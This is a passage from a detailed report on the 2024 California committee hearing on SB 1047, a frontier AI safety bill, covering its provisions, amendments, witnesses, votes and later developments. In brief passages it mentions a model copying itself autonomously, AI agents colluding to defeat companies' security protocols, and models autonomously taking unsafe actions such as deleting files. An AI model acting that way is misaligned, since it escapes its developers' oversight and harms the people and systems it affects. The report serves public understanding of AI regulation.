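# The California Senate Governmental Organization Committee hearing on SB 1047, 23 April 2024

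## The bill, the committee and the vote

On 23 April 2024 the California Senate's Governmental Organization Committee heard SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models to check whether the models could help someone cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to take precautions if so. It had cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee three weeks earlier. The Governmental Organization Committee voted 11 to 0 to send it on to the Appropriations Committee, with no vote recorded for the other five members. Both houses of the legislature later passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

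### What the bill required

Wiener rewrote the bill repeatedly. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve texts between the introduction on 7 February and the final version of 3 September. The committee considered the fourth, dated 16 April and printed in the California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

Nearly everything in that text depended on whether a model was a "covered model". A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, and the total used in training measures how much computation went into a model.) A model also qualified if it was trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024 on the usual benchmarks. Wiener told the committee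 that training on this scale would cost over $100 million, but in April the bill's definition contained no dollar figure. Encode Justice, a youth organisation and one of the bill's three co-sponsors, wrote to the Judiciary Committee that no covered model yet publicly existed, according to the analyses reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

The danger the bill aimed at had a name too: "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use a covered model to enable any of these harms:

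- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost $500 million or more, in one incident or several related ones;
- damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would break the Penal Code if a human did the same;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition covered only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. But a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out, so a developer could not call a model safe merely because it behaved well when training ended.

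The developer of a covered model could either claim a "limited duty exemption", which lifted most of the bill's duties, or take those duties on. To claim the exemption, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. Because a model cannot be tested before it is trained, the bill let the developer claim the exemption if the planned model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than either a smaller model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities or another model that already had the exemption. The developer had to certify the basis for its claim to the state under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an error in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of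 finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary duties.

Those ordinary duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping every copy and derivative in its custody, control or possession. It had to follow "covered guidance", the bill's term for official guidance and relevant industry practice. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, give a copy to the state and review it every year. The protocol, the bill's central requirement, had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent the harms if it did. It also had to specify which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, in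 enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms remained, the developer was not to start training.

After training, the developer had to test what the model could do. A model that passed could still get the exemption. If it did not pass, the developer needed reasonable safeguards before any commercial, public or widespread use. These had to guard against people using the model to cause the listed harms, and against people building a derivative model that did so. (A derivative model is a copy or modified version of an existing model, or a combination of one with other software.) The developer also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that any resulting harm could be traced to the model and the user responsible. It again could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. After that, the chief technology officer or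 someone more senior had to sign a certificate of compliance each year under penalty of perjury, and the developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Under the bill, developers would assess their own models and report to the state, but they would not need a licence or any other official approval before releasing a model. The Attorney General could sue violators. A court could then impose a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The court could also award damages, including punitive damages. If there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, it could issue injunctions, including an order to delete the model. A separate paragraph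 of the bill allowed the court to order a full shutdown without that condition.

The bill imposed some duties on companies that rent out computing power. An operator of a large cluster had to identify any customer who used enough of it to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose, and keep records for seven years. To count as a "computing cluster" under the bill, a system needed a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Cluster operators, and developers selling access to covered models, also had to publish uniform prices. Developers could not retaliate against employees who took evidence of violations to the Attorney General.

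The bill would also have created the Frontier Model Division and CalCompute within the state's Department of Technology. The division was to receive the developers' certificates, publish summaries of them, advise the Attorney General on possible violations and issue guidance. By 1 July 2026 it was to explain in more technical detail which models were covered and which could claim the exemption. It could charge fees to meet its costs. CalCompute was to be a public cloud computing cluster for research into the safe deployment of large models and for what the bill called "equitable innovation". The CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only if a future state budget included money for them.

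### Why two committees heard it

On 14 February the Senate referred the bill to two policy committees, first Judiciary and then Governmental Organization (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*, 2024). The split follows the bill's contents fairly closely, because lawsuits by the Attorney General, damages and whistleblower protection suit a judiciary committee, and a new office in a state department belongs with the committee that oversees state agencies.

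The California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *2023–24 Legislative Bill Summary* sorts two years of bills under headings such as alcoholic beverages, horse racing, public gaming, emergency services and state agencies, including the Department of Technology. On the morning it heard SB 1047, the committee also considered whether to let alcohol companies sponsor events at the Hollywood Forever cemetery. The committee did not specialize in AI, but it had handled several bills on how state government should use AI, some of them written by its chair, Senator Bill Dodd.

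The Judiciary Committee had passed SB 1047 on 2 April by 9 votes to 0, with all nine votes coming from Democrats. The committee's two Republicans, Roger Niello and Scott Wilk, did not vote, according to the roll call in Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). Wilk was also vice chair of the Governmental Organization Committee, so the bill would come before him again. Each committee included one of the bill's coauthors, Henry Stern in Judiciary and Richard Roth in Governmental Organization.

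The motion before the second committee was "do pass" and re-refer to Appropriations. "Do pass" is a recommendation that the full Senate approve a bill, and the re-referral sends the bill to another committee first. SB 1047 was labelled "Fiscal committee: yes" because it would cost the state money, so it went next to Appropriations, which examines costs. The Judiciary Committee's motion had been "do pass as amended, but first amend". The second committee had nothing left to amend on 23 April because Wiener had put his changes into the text a week before. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary For 4/16/2024* (2024) records the amendment and the setting of the hearing date on the same day.

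### The hearing

When Dodd opened the meeting, too few senators had arrived for a quorum, the minimum number of members a committee needs in order to vote. He therefore convened it as a subcommittee, which could take testimony and leave the votes for later. He called SB 1047 first. Wiener opened by saying it was good to "hang out with the two of you", meaning Dodd and Wilk, as the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024) has it. (The transcript is machine-made, and in places it attaches the wrong name to a speaker.)

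Wiener listed the amendments he had agreed on with the Judiciary Committee and then made his case, which rested largely on Congress's failure to act. He was about to name a startup that supported the bill when Dodd, who had to present his own bill in another committee, interrupted him. Wilk took the chair and presided over all the testimony that followed Wiener's presentation. Wiener then named the startup as Imbue, an AI company that he said the bill would cover.

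Each witness had two minutes. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, spoke about the concentration of computing power in a few companies and about CalCompute. Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, spoke about the risks of advanced models and young people's stake in them.

Wilk then invited what California legislators call "me too" testimony, in which people give only their name, organisation and position. Three supporters spoke. Lea-Ann Tratten of the firm Tratten Price represented the third co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Ari Kagan said he had founded a generative AI startup and was advising on the bill. Landon Klein spoke for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. His line appears under Gandhi's name in the transcript.

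Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce was the only full witness against the bill, standing in for a colleague who was held up in another committee. Wilk offered him extra time because nobody else was waiting to testify on that side, but Golombek said he would not need it. He objected mainly that the bill's requirements were vague and perhaps technically impossible to meet, and he asked the state to wait for federal standards. Dylan Hoffman of TechNet, a technology industry association, briefly stated his opposition, aligned himself with the Chamber, and said he looked forward to working on amendments.

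Only a small share of those who had taken a side on the bill attended the hearing. The committee staff's written analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, lists 43 supporting organisations, including the co-sponsors, and 12 opponents.

Senator Bob Archuleta asked the committee's only question, which was whether developers were taking security seriously enough. Wiener replied that some companies already ran the kinds of tests the bill called for and that he wanted all of them to. He added that he had chosen not to require licensing or government approval before release.

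By then Dodd was back, and Wilk asked him for permission to speak. Wilk said he had abstained in Judiciary because, for many of the senators, "a lot of this is over our heads". Since then he had been reading about AI and had come to see many benefits and many dangers. He would now vote for Wiener's bill because the federal government was not acting, so "somebody's got to do it", and because he thought the technology was potentially very dangerous: "I really would rather err on the side of safety than innovation."

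Wilk now agreed with Wiener that the state should step in, but he did not mention any provision of the bill or respond to Golombek's objections to its drafting. Dodd spoke more briefly, saying that "we've got to have guardrails", that he appreciated the amendments Wiener had accepted, and that he would recommend an aye vote. Wiener closed with one sentence asking for an aye vote.

### The vote

The committee did not vote then because it still lacked a quorum. Dodd promised a vote later and moved on. The committee heard the cemetery bill and two others, and had a quorum only when it reached SB 984, a bill on labour agreements for public construction projects.

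Well into the meeting, Dodd began taking the pending votes. He started with the consent calendar, a batch of uncontroversial bills that a committee passes together, which received eleven votes. SB 1047 came next. The secretary pointed out that no one had moved the bill, so Archuleta moved it, and seven members voted aye on the first roll call. Dodd then put the bill "on call", which keeps the vote open for members who have not yet voted.

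Seven ayes were probably not enough. The California Senate's summary for 16 April shows another bill, SB 938, failing in committee with eight ayes and four noes, which suggests that a bill needs the votes of a majority of all the committee's members, present or not. Under that rule, not voting would have the same effect as voting no. The secretary read out sixteen names for the cemetery bill on the morning of the hearing, so a majority would be nine.

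At the end of the meeting, Dodd lifted the calls and had the secretary go through the open rolls again. Four more senators voted for SB 1047. The transcript doesn't give the final count, but LegiScan lists 11 ayes, no noes and five members absent.

LegiScan marks the five senators who did not vote as absent, which is misleading. Just before Dodd reopened the roll on SB 1047, the consent calendar closed at sixteen to zero, so every member of the committee had voted on something by then. In the first round, eleven senators voted on the consent calendar and only seven on SB 1047 immediately afterwards. Senators had been coming and going all morning, so a few may have been out of the room, but some of the five very likely chose not to vote. LegiScan also marks two senators as absent for the Judiciary vote, though one of them, Wilk, said he had deliberately abstained. The 11 to 0 result therefore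 shows that no senator on the committee was willing to vote against the bill that day, but not that all sixteen supported it.

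## The amendments presented at the hearing

Wiener began his presentation on 23 April by listing eight amendments, all already in the printed bill. He said they had come out of a "colloquy" with Senator Thomas Umberg, the chair of the Judiciary Committee. The Governmental Organization Committee added no others.

### The Judiciary hearing of 2 April

Senators said much more about the bill at this hearing than they did three weeks later. Umberg introduced it as one of the most important bills of the year and "a work in progress", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old president of Encode Justice, and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund testified for it. Witnesses from the California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, testified against it.

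Senator Dave Min, who had a background in banking, doubted that the state could pay for regulators good enough to judge such complicated risks. He asked Wiener to consider a stripped-down version, but said he would vote aye. Niello said that California's rules could not stop harms from models built elsewhere, and that he had too many questions about the bill to support it yet. María Elena Durazo wanted the bill to address unequal access to technology more deliberately. Aisha Wahab, who had worked in the industry, called the bill a starting point and moved it.

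Umberg had to leave before the vote, so he first went through his concerns with Wiener on the record. Many were points of legal drafting, which he raised "lawyer to lawyer", and Wiener either agreed with him or offered to work on the wording. Umberg then said that Wiener had committed to resolving all of them.

Wiener made one exception, for the Chamber of Progress witness's argument that the bill protected established companies because it regulated newly trained models more heavily than derivatives of existing ones. Umberg called this a legitimate concern and asked the opponents for specific wording. Wiener said he fundamentally disagreed with the premise and was not agreeing to make amendments based on it.

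Umberg also wanted to phase the bill in because he did not believe the state could have every part of it working by 1 January 2025. Wiener was open to that for some parts, but he wanted the safety evaluations to start very quickly. The text of 16 April has no general phase-in.

When Umberg left, Wilk took the chair and called the vote. The count was eight to zero, and Wilk left the roll open for Umberg, who voted aye, making it nine to zero.

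### The small amendments of 8 April

When the Judiciary Committee passed the bill "as amended", the amendments were a few minor changes that Wiener had accepted at the start of the hearing, before Umberg raised anything. They were added to the text on 8 April. One added coauthors. Another replaced the definition of artificial intelligence, which had required a system to be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", with one that required only that it "may operate" that way. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), explains that dozens of AI bills were before the legislature and that staff wanted them to share a definition. The change probably made little difference to which developers had to comply, since that depended on computing power.

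The third change corrected a drafting error in the definition of a covered model. The definition had two tests, one for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and one for models that perform as well as those. In March, both tests included the phrase "in 2024". In the first test, the phrase could have limited the law to models trained during 2024, and according to a footnote in the staff analysis, Wiener had meant to remove it from there. By 16 April it appeared only in the second test. The staff analysis quotes the second test as it stood before the amendment, with the phrase included, so there is no sign that Wiener removed the phrase from the definition and later restored it.

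The second test fixes the standard of comparison at what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same performance with less computing power, so this test would gradually have brought smaller models under the bill. When Umberg said that counting operations would soon be an outdated measure, Wiener pointed to this test.

### The eight changes Wiener listed

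Wiener amended the bill on 16 April in response to Umberg. The California Senate recorded the changes as "author's amendments", meaning that Wiener made them without a committee vote. FastDemocracy dates the Governmental Organization Committee's analysis to 19 April.

**Covered guidance.** Developers had to follow all "covered guidance", and industry groups had complained that nobody could tell what this included. Judiciary staff partly agreed, calling the bill's language "arguably overly vague". In March the term took in four kinds of material:

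- applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency;
- industry best practices;
- safety standards and practices widely accepted among experts at universities and nonprofits;
- applicable standards from standard-setting organisations.

Wiener cut the last two and limited the first two to material relevant to managing the safety risks of models that may have hazardous capabilities. A developer would no longer have had to keep track of expert opinion in universities and nonprofits, but would still have had to work out what counted as an industry best practice, one of the phrases the industry groups had singled out. Standard-setting organisations kept a smaller role, because a separate clause required any other measures reasonably necessary in light of their guidance.

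**Which models are covered or exempt.** Judiciary staff had asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as "commonly used" in the second test. The March text did not specify this. Wiener proposed to settle it through technical guidance, due from the Frontier Model Division by 1 July 2026. In writing the guidance, the division would have to consider any similar federal thresholds and how much computing power had gone into models already found to have, or to lack, hazardous capabilities. It would have to review the guidance at least every two years.

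Umberg had suggested letting the division change the metrics itself, but the amendment only let it explain the 10^26 threshold. If the act had taken effect on 1 January 2025, the date Umberg was working from, developers could have waited eighteen months for that explanation.

**Jury instructions.** Model jury instructions are standard explanations of the law for judges to read to juries. Umberg pointed out that the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, normally writes them. The March text had the Frontier Model Division draft instructions and submit them to the council. The amended text kept this but added that the council "may, at its discretion, adopt" them, so the council could ignore the drafts. Wiener also changed which lawsuits the instructions were for, from those brought by individuals injured by a hazardous capability to those over violations of the developers'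 duties.

Umberg had noticed a conflict between two provisions. One protected a developer that wrongly judged its model safe in good faith and reported the error in time. The other denied protection to a developer relying on an "unreasonable" judgment, meaning one that overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in testing. An honest mistake could easily fall under both. Under the amendment, an error reported under the first provision would no longer count as unreasonable. The protection still applied only to judgments made before training, and a developer that discovered its mistake months after training ended would have missed the 30-day limit for reporting it.

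The amended text listed punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, among the relief a court could order. The March text allowed "monetary damages to persons aggrieved" and did not mention punitive ones. Umberg told Wiener that for harms defined by statute, a court could not award punitive damages unless the bill included them. Wiener thought they should be available, for instance against someone who built a model intending to shut off the country's water systems. He described the change as a clarification, but if Umberg was right about the law, it created a remedy that the bill had lacked.

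The March text protected whistleblowers who went to the Attorney General. The amendment also required developers to set up an internal process through which employees could anonymously report a suspected violation, or false or materially misleading statements about the safety protocol. The company had to update the employee at least monthly on its response. At least once a quarter, it also had to share the reports and its responses with officers and directors who had no conflict of interest, which would have made it harder for them to claim later that they had not known. But Wiener limited the bill's employee remedies under the Labor Code to the older protections against gagging and retaliation, so an employee could not have used them merely because the company had no internal process.

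**Safety incidents.** The bill required developers to report certain incidents to the state, including a covered model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had asked for. The amendment added that the behaviour must materially increase the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. If a model repeatedly deleted a customer's files on its own, the developer would probably have had to report it under the March wording but probably not under the April wording, unless the behaviour also pointed towards one of the bill's catastrophic harms. The new condition did not apply to the other kinds of incident, such as theft of the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves).

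**Joint and several liability.** When defendants are jointly and severally liable, a claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Suppose a court orders two companies to pay $100 million, and finds the first 1 per cent responsible and the second 99 per cent. If each owes only its own share, the first pays $1 million, and the other $99 million goes unpaid if the second is overseas and out of reach. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect all $100 million from the first, which then has to try to recover $99 million from the second.

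The March text made defendants jointly and severally liable "in the apportionment of penalties". Umberg objected, asking whether a $10 million company should be liable for the failure of a $100 billion company that no longer existed. Wiener replied that he did not want a company to escape liability because the party mainly responsible was abroad, but he offered to add safeguards against extreme results.

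He deleted the sentence instead. According to CalMatters' transcript of the 23 April hearing, he told the committee that existing law already provided for joint and several liability and that he had not wanted the bill to seem to override it. "It's not our intent to remove joint and several liability from the equation," he said.

If existing law would already make Umberg's small company pay the whole sum, deleting the sentence did not protect it. It is also unclear how far existing law would have replaced the deleted sentence, because that sentence concerned civil penalties, not compensation for victims, and Wiener did not say which law made defendants jointly liable for such penalties.

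Joint and several liability remained in one clause, on affiliated companies. A court had to disregard the formal separation between the companies and hold them jointly and severally liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or an injunction. For example, a parent company could not have avoided penalties by putting its model in a subsidiary with no assets.

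### The changes he did not list

Wiener did not list some of the more important changes of 16 April. The most visible of these renamed the "positive safety determination" a "limited duty exemption". The test stayed the same, but the old name sounded like a finding that a model was safe, while the new one describes the legal result, fewer duties for the developer.

The replacement was not quite complete. The bill's text of 16 April no longer defined "positive safety determination", but its clause on testing after training still referred to whether the developer could make one.

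Besides changing the name, Wiener made the determination optional. In the March version, a developer "shall" determine, before training a covered model, whether it could make the safety determination. In the April version, it "may" determine whether the model qualified for the exemption. Industry groups had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the March version was a catch-22, because a developer had to test a model to know that it was safe but could not train it until it knew. The committee's staff answered that the groups had misread the bill, which required developers to ask the question but let them train under safeguards if the answer was no. The staff were right about the text, and the amendment made this clearer by letting a developer that expected to fail skip the question and go straight to the safeguards. The developer still had to test the model after training.

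The Attorney General's role changed in a similar way. Under the March text, an Attorney General with "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating the law "shall commence" a civil action. Umberg had asked what reasonable cause meant, since it was not a settled legal term like probable cause or reasonable suspicion. Wiener conceded the point and said he would either define the phrase or take it out. The April text drops it and provides that an Attorney General who "finds" a violation "may bring" an action, leaving the decision to sue with the Attorney General. That discretion matters more because the enforcement section gave only that office the power to sue.

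At least one unlisted change made the bill stricter. The bill already required a developer's safety protocol to describe how its tests allowed for later modifications to the model. Wiener added a requirement to describe how the tests accounted for the possibility that someone would use the model to modify models, or to create another covered model, in a way that might generate hazardous capabilities.

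## The case for the bill

After listing the amendments, Wiener argued that California should regulate AI instead of leaving it to Congress. He said he would welcome a strong federal law, but Congress had failed to act on social media and data privacy despite years of support from both parties, and was now "paralyzed" on AI. He said that waiting would repeat those mistakes, and that California, as the centre of the industry, should lead until Congress passed a law.

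Wiener did not think President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was enough either. The order required companies training very large models to report to the federal government, and SB 1047 used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. But Wiener said an executive order lacks the full force of a law and "can be revoked in a heartbeat". Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

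This warning has held up better than anything else the supporters said that morning, because Congress did not fill the gap. In September 2026, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom still cited "inaction by Congress" to justify California's AI laws. By then he had vetoed SB 1047 and signed other AI bills, so the argument supports state regulation in general more than it supports this bill.

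### Which companies would have to comply

Wiener expected opponents to say that the bill would hold back innovation. He said that he represented the "absolute epicenter of AI innovation" and would never want to undermine it. The duties, he said, fell only on developers of extremely large models, which would cost over $100 million to train. He had earlier told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the vast majority of AI startups would have "zero new duties", according to the committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

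The $100 million was only an estimate. If the price of computing had halved, a company could have trained a model above the threshold for about half as much and would still have had the same duties. A later text, reproduced in ETO's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, added dollar amounts to the definition, including a $10 million threshold for the cost of fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data).

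Wiener had explained to the Judiciary Committee why he set the bill's threshold at 10^26 operations. A model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, but its performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, and tests suggested that they lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs. A model ten times larger would not necessarily have such capabilities, but nobody could rule them out without testing.

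The Center for AI Safety, writing as a co-sponsor, supported the point with a statement from METR, a nonprofit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. METR's researchers thought that developers of models more capable than GPT-4 and Claude now needed to check carefully whether those models could copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm, because "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to".

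Wiener also said that California developers had already taken important first steps in safe development. This made the bill look easy to comply with, but it also raised the question of why a law was needed. He said he wanted every company to do what some already did. A legal duty would also have stopped a company from dropping its tests when a competitor was about to release something first, although Wiener did not argue this at the hearing.

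He also argued that people will not widely adopt a new technology unless they trust it to be safe. He gave no evidence that SB 1047 would increase their trust. The bill's safety duties addressed catastrophes rather than the problems ordinary users are more likely to encounter, such as wrong answers or leaked personal data.

He gave Imbue as an example of a startup in favour, saying it would be subject to the bill and had sent a letter supporting it without qualification. The Judiciary Committee's list of supporters includes Imbue but does not show whether its support was unqualified. No covered model yet publicly existed, so Imbue would have come under the rules for developers only if it set out to train a much larger model than any then available. Support from a company that expects to be regulated still counts for more than support from one that does not. The staff named OpenAI, Anthropic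 and Google as examples of companies with frontier models, but none of the three was on the list of supporters or, under its own name, on the list of opponents.

### Archuleta's question

Senator Archuleta asked whether developers were "taking this to the next level when it comes to security", and what would happen if someone broke the rules. Wiener mostly talked about safety testing. He described red teaming, in which a company has someone else try to push its model into doing something harmful, and said that companies already used such methods. He said that if the tests showed that a model might shut down the electricity grid, the developer should take steps to prevent it. "We're not asking for perfection," he said, explaining that nobody can reduce risk to zero.

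He then pointed out that some people wanted the government to license developers or approve each model before release, and that he had left both requirements out of SB 1047. The bill's text supports him on this. It also supports his claim that the bill did not demand perfection, since it required only "reasonable assurance".

Wiener's phrase "basic safety testing" understated the bill's requirements, which included yearly certificates under penalty of perjury. No official would decide beforehand whether a model was safe enough to release, but the Attorney General could challenge the developer's decision in court afterwards. Wiener also described outsiders attacking a model, but the bill was looser than that and let a company test its own.

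Wiener did not mention the provision that answered Archuleta's question most directly, the duty to protect models without the exemption against theft and misuse.

### The dangers

Wiener gave the committee one example of AI's potential benefits and one of its potential harms, without naming the study behind either. He said that a model had recently created a new antibiotic, and that in 2022 another had come up with tens of thousands of new poisons that he described as at least as deadly as the worst known nerve agents.

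Even taken at face value, the toxin example only weakly supports this bill. If the largest models in early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations, then no model from 2022 had come near the bill's threshold. The example suggests that AI can help design poisons, but that it can do so with a much smaller model than those the bill covered. Making a weapon also takes much more than designing a toxic molecule on a computer.

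Wiener also said that two of the most cited researchers in machine learning supported the bill. He probably meant Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Judiciary staff described in similar terms. The staff noted that both had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not endorse any bill.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said advanced models could help someone design biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The bill's definition of hazardous capability included both. Gandhi called these risks "real and urgent" but, with two minutes to speak, gave no evidence of how close existing models were to posing them.

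Newsom's September 2026 order referred to several "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". It also described AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. These incidents make Gandhi's concern look less speculative than it may have sounded in 2024. An attempt does not show that the AI gave much useful help, but the bill was meant to make developers find out before release whether it could.

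The rest of Gandhi's case was about young people, who would "bear the brunt" of decisions made now. Gandhi said government had failed them on climate change, gun violence and mental health, and should not do the same with AI. The comparison with climate change is limited, because climate damage builds up over decades and so falls more heavily on people who are young today, whereas an attack on the power grid would hit every age group at once. Young people have a more distinctive stake in AI's slower effects on society, which SB 1047 mostly did not regulate.

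Gandhi also claimed to speak for "the millions of young people I represent". By Gandhi's own count, Encode Justice had 1,000 members.

### Computing power

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action talked about market power and left catastrophic risk to the others. She argued that computing capacity does more than anything else to enable or limit AI development. It is very expensive, and a handful of companies control it, so they "determine who gets to use it and therefore what gets created". As a result, she said, cutting-edge research mostly serves those companies' profits.

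She offered two remedies: fair and transparent pricing, and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Her organisation explained the first in a letter to the Judiciary Committee. Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and owned businesses further up and down the supply chain, so they could give some competitors better prices than others. The bill's rule on uniform prices was meant to stop this, though cloud companies could still give free or cheaper computing to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

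To show how concentrated the market was, Olle cited a warning that more than 90 AI partnerships and investments led back to six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. She attributed the warning to a "UK minister for competitive markets", probably meaning Britain's competition regulator. The count doesn't measure how much control each deal gave the companies.

She also said that Meta planned to buy 350,000 specialised chips while "Stanford's key AI research lab" had 68 of its own. Both numbers match a March 2024 *Washington Post* article that Judiciary staff quoted. But the 68 chips belonged to Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group, so the ratio of roughly 5,000 to one compares a whole company's planned purchases with one research group's chips.

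The same article contained better evidence for her argument. In 2022 the technology industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and universities produced three, whereas in 2014 most AI breakthroughs had come from universities. Nearly 70 per cent of people with AI doctorates were going into private industry, up from 21 per cent two decades earlier. This shift into industry also suggests a limit to what a public cluster could do, because researchers were leaving for higher pay as well as for chips.

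Olle said CalCompute would let academics and other researchers develop large systems for the public good, even where there was no profit in it. She compared it with California's investment in stem cell research and with the Lawrence Livermore and Berkeley laboratories, although the two laboratories belong to the federal Department of Energy.

The bill did not specify how large CalCompute should be. It required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to study existing cloud companies and their prices, and to work out who should get access and on what terms. It provided no money. Wiener estimated that a single training run at the bill's threshold would cost over $100 million, so a cluster able to do what Olle described would have needed a very large budget.

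CalCompute was the least divisive part of the bill. Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047, praised CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, worried about a clause that allowed private donations, because the most likely donors were the companies the bill was meant to regulate. It asked Wiener to limit these donations and prioritize public funding.

### What became of CalCompute

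Wiener scaled back the plan before the legislature passed SB 1047. A later draft, summarised in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, no longer required the state to create the cluster. It would have set up a consortium to write a framework for one, and only if a state budget funded the work. Newsom vetoed the bill.

Wiener brought the consortium back the next year in SB 53. The early bill had only two parts, CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and the Governmental Organization Committee passed it 13–0, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Staff again quoted the year-old figures of 350,000 and 68 chips. Wiener later added safety rules for developers, and Newsom signed the bill in 2025.

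The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the final plan. Fourteen members, drawn from universities and national laboratories, labour organisations, public interest groups and technical experts, would design the cluster and try to place it within the University of California. The Government Operations Agency would send their report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. As in the last version of SB 1047, none of this would take effect until the legislature provided money.

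It had not done so by the spring of 2026. In May the state left CalCompute out of its budget, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May lists five items under the Government Operations Agency, none of them CalCompute. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which was campaigning for the money, reported that nobody had appointed the fourteen members.

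An independent group then formed its own consortium. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the agency "gave us their blessing". The researchers taking part, from seven California universities, plan to report by 1 January on what computing power the state already has, who still needs it and how institutions could share it. A nonprofit named CalCompute, which states that it is not a government agency, has also asked the public for donations towards a framework report. These groups can do much of the research that SB 53 called for, but neither is the body it described, whose members state officials were to choose.

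California's campuses have been pooling chips without CalCompute. In March 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) counted 1,044 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, in a network shared by more than 20 campuses. That is fifteen times what Olle's Stanford group had, but about 0.3 per cent of what Meta was planning to buy in 2024. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) reported that some technology companies have hundreds of thousands of these chips, or even millions.

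On 16 November 2026 the Government Operations Agency recommended that the state establish CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated cluster. Its main reason, which was closer to Wiener's concerns than to Olle's, was that independent researchers need computing power to test advanced models and check whether safety measures work. The agency proposed funding the cluster with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, which review models for safety risks. Romo supports the idea but considers safety testing only a small part of what communities need from public computing.

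## The case against the bill, and what became of the objections

Ben Golombek told the committee that the California Chamber of Commerce shared Wiener's goal of safe AI but thought the bill unworkable. Dylan Hoffman of TechNet simply agreed with him. For details, Golombek referred the senators to a letter from a coalition of industry associations led by the Chamber. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had quoted the letter at length three weeks earlier, and the Chamber had also set out its objections in a report on 5 April.

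The letter and the report make a stronger case than Golombek had time to make. They argue that the bill would punish developers under standards not yet written, for harm done by people the developers did not control. Careful companies in California would respond by building and releasing less, while developers elsewhere would carry on. Californians would then have fewer good AI systems to defend them against bad ones.

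The Senate passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly's privacy committee rewrote much of it in June, and in August Wiener made further concessions, some of which the AI company Anthropic had suggested. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53.

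### Vague terms

Golombek called the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible", according to CalMatters. His examples were the terms for covered models, positive safety determinations and hazardous capability. Wiener had renamed the positive safety determination a week earlier, so Golombek was probably working from the coalition's letter about the March version. The slip mattered little because the test was the same.

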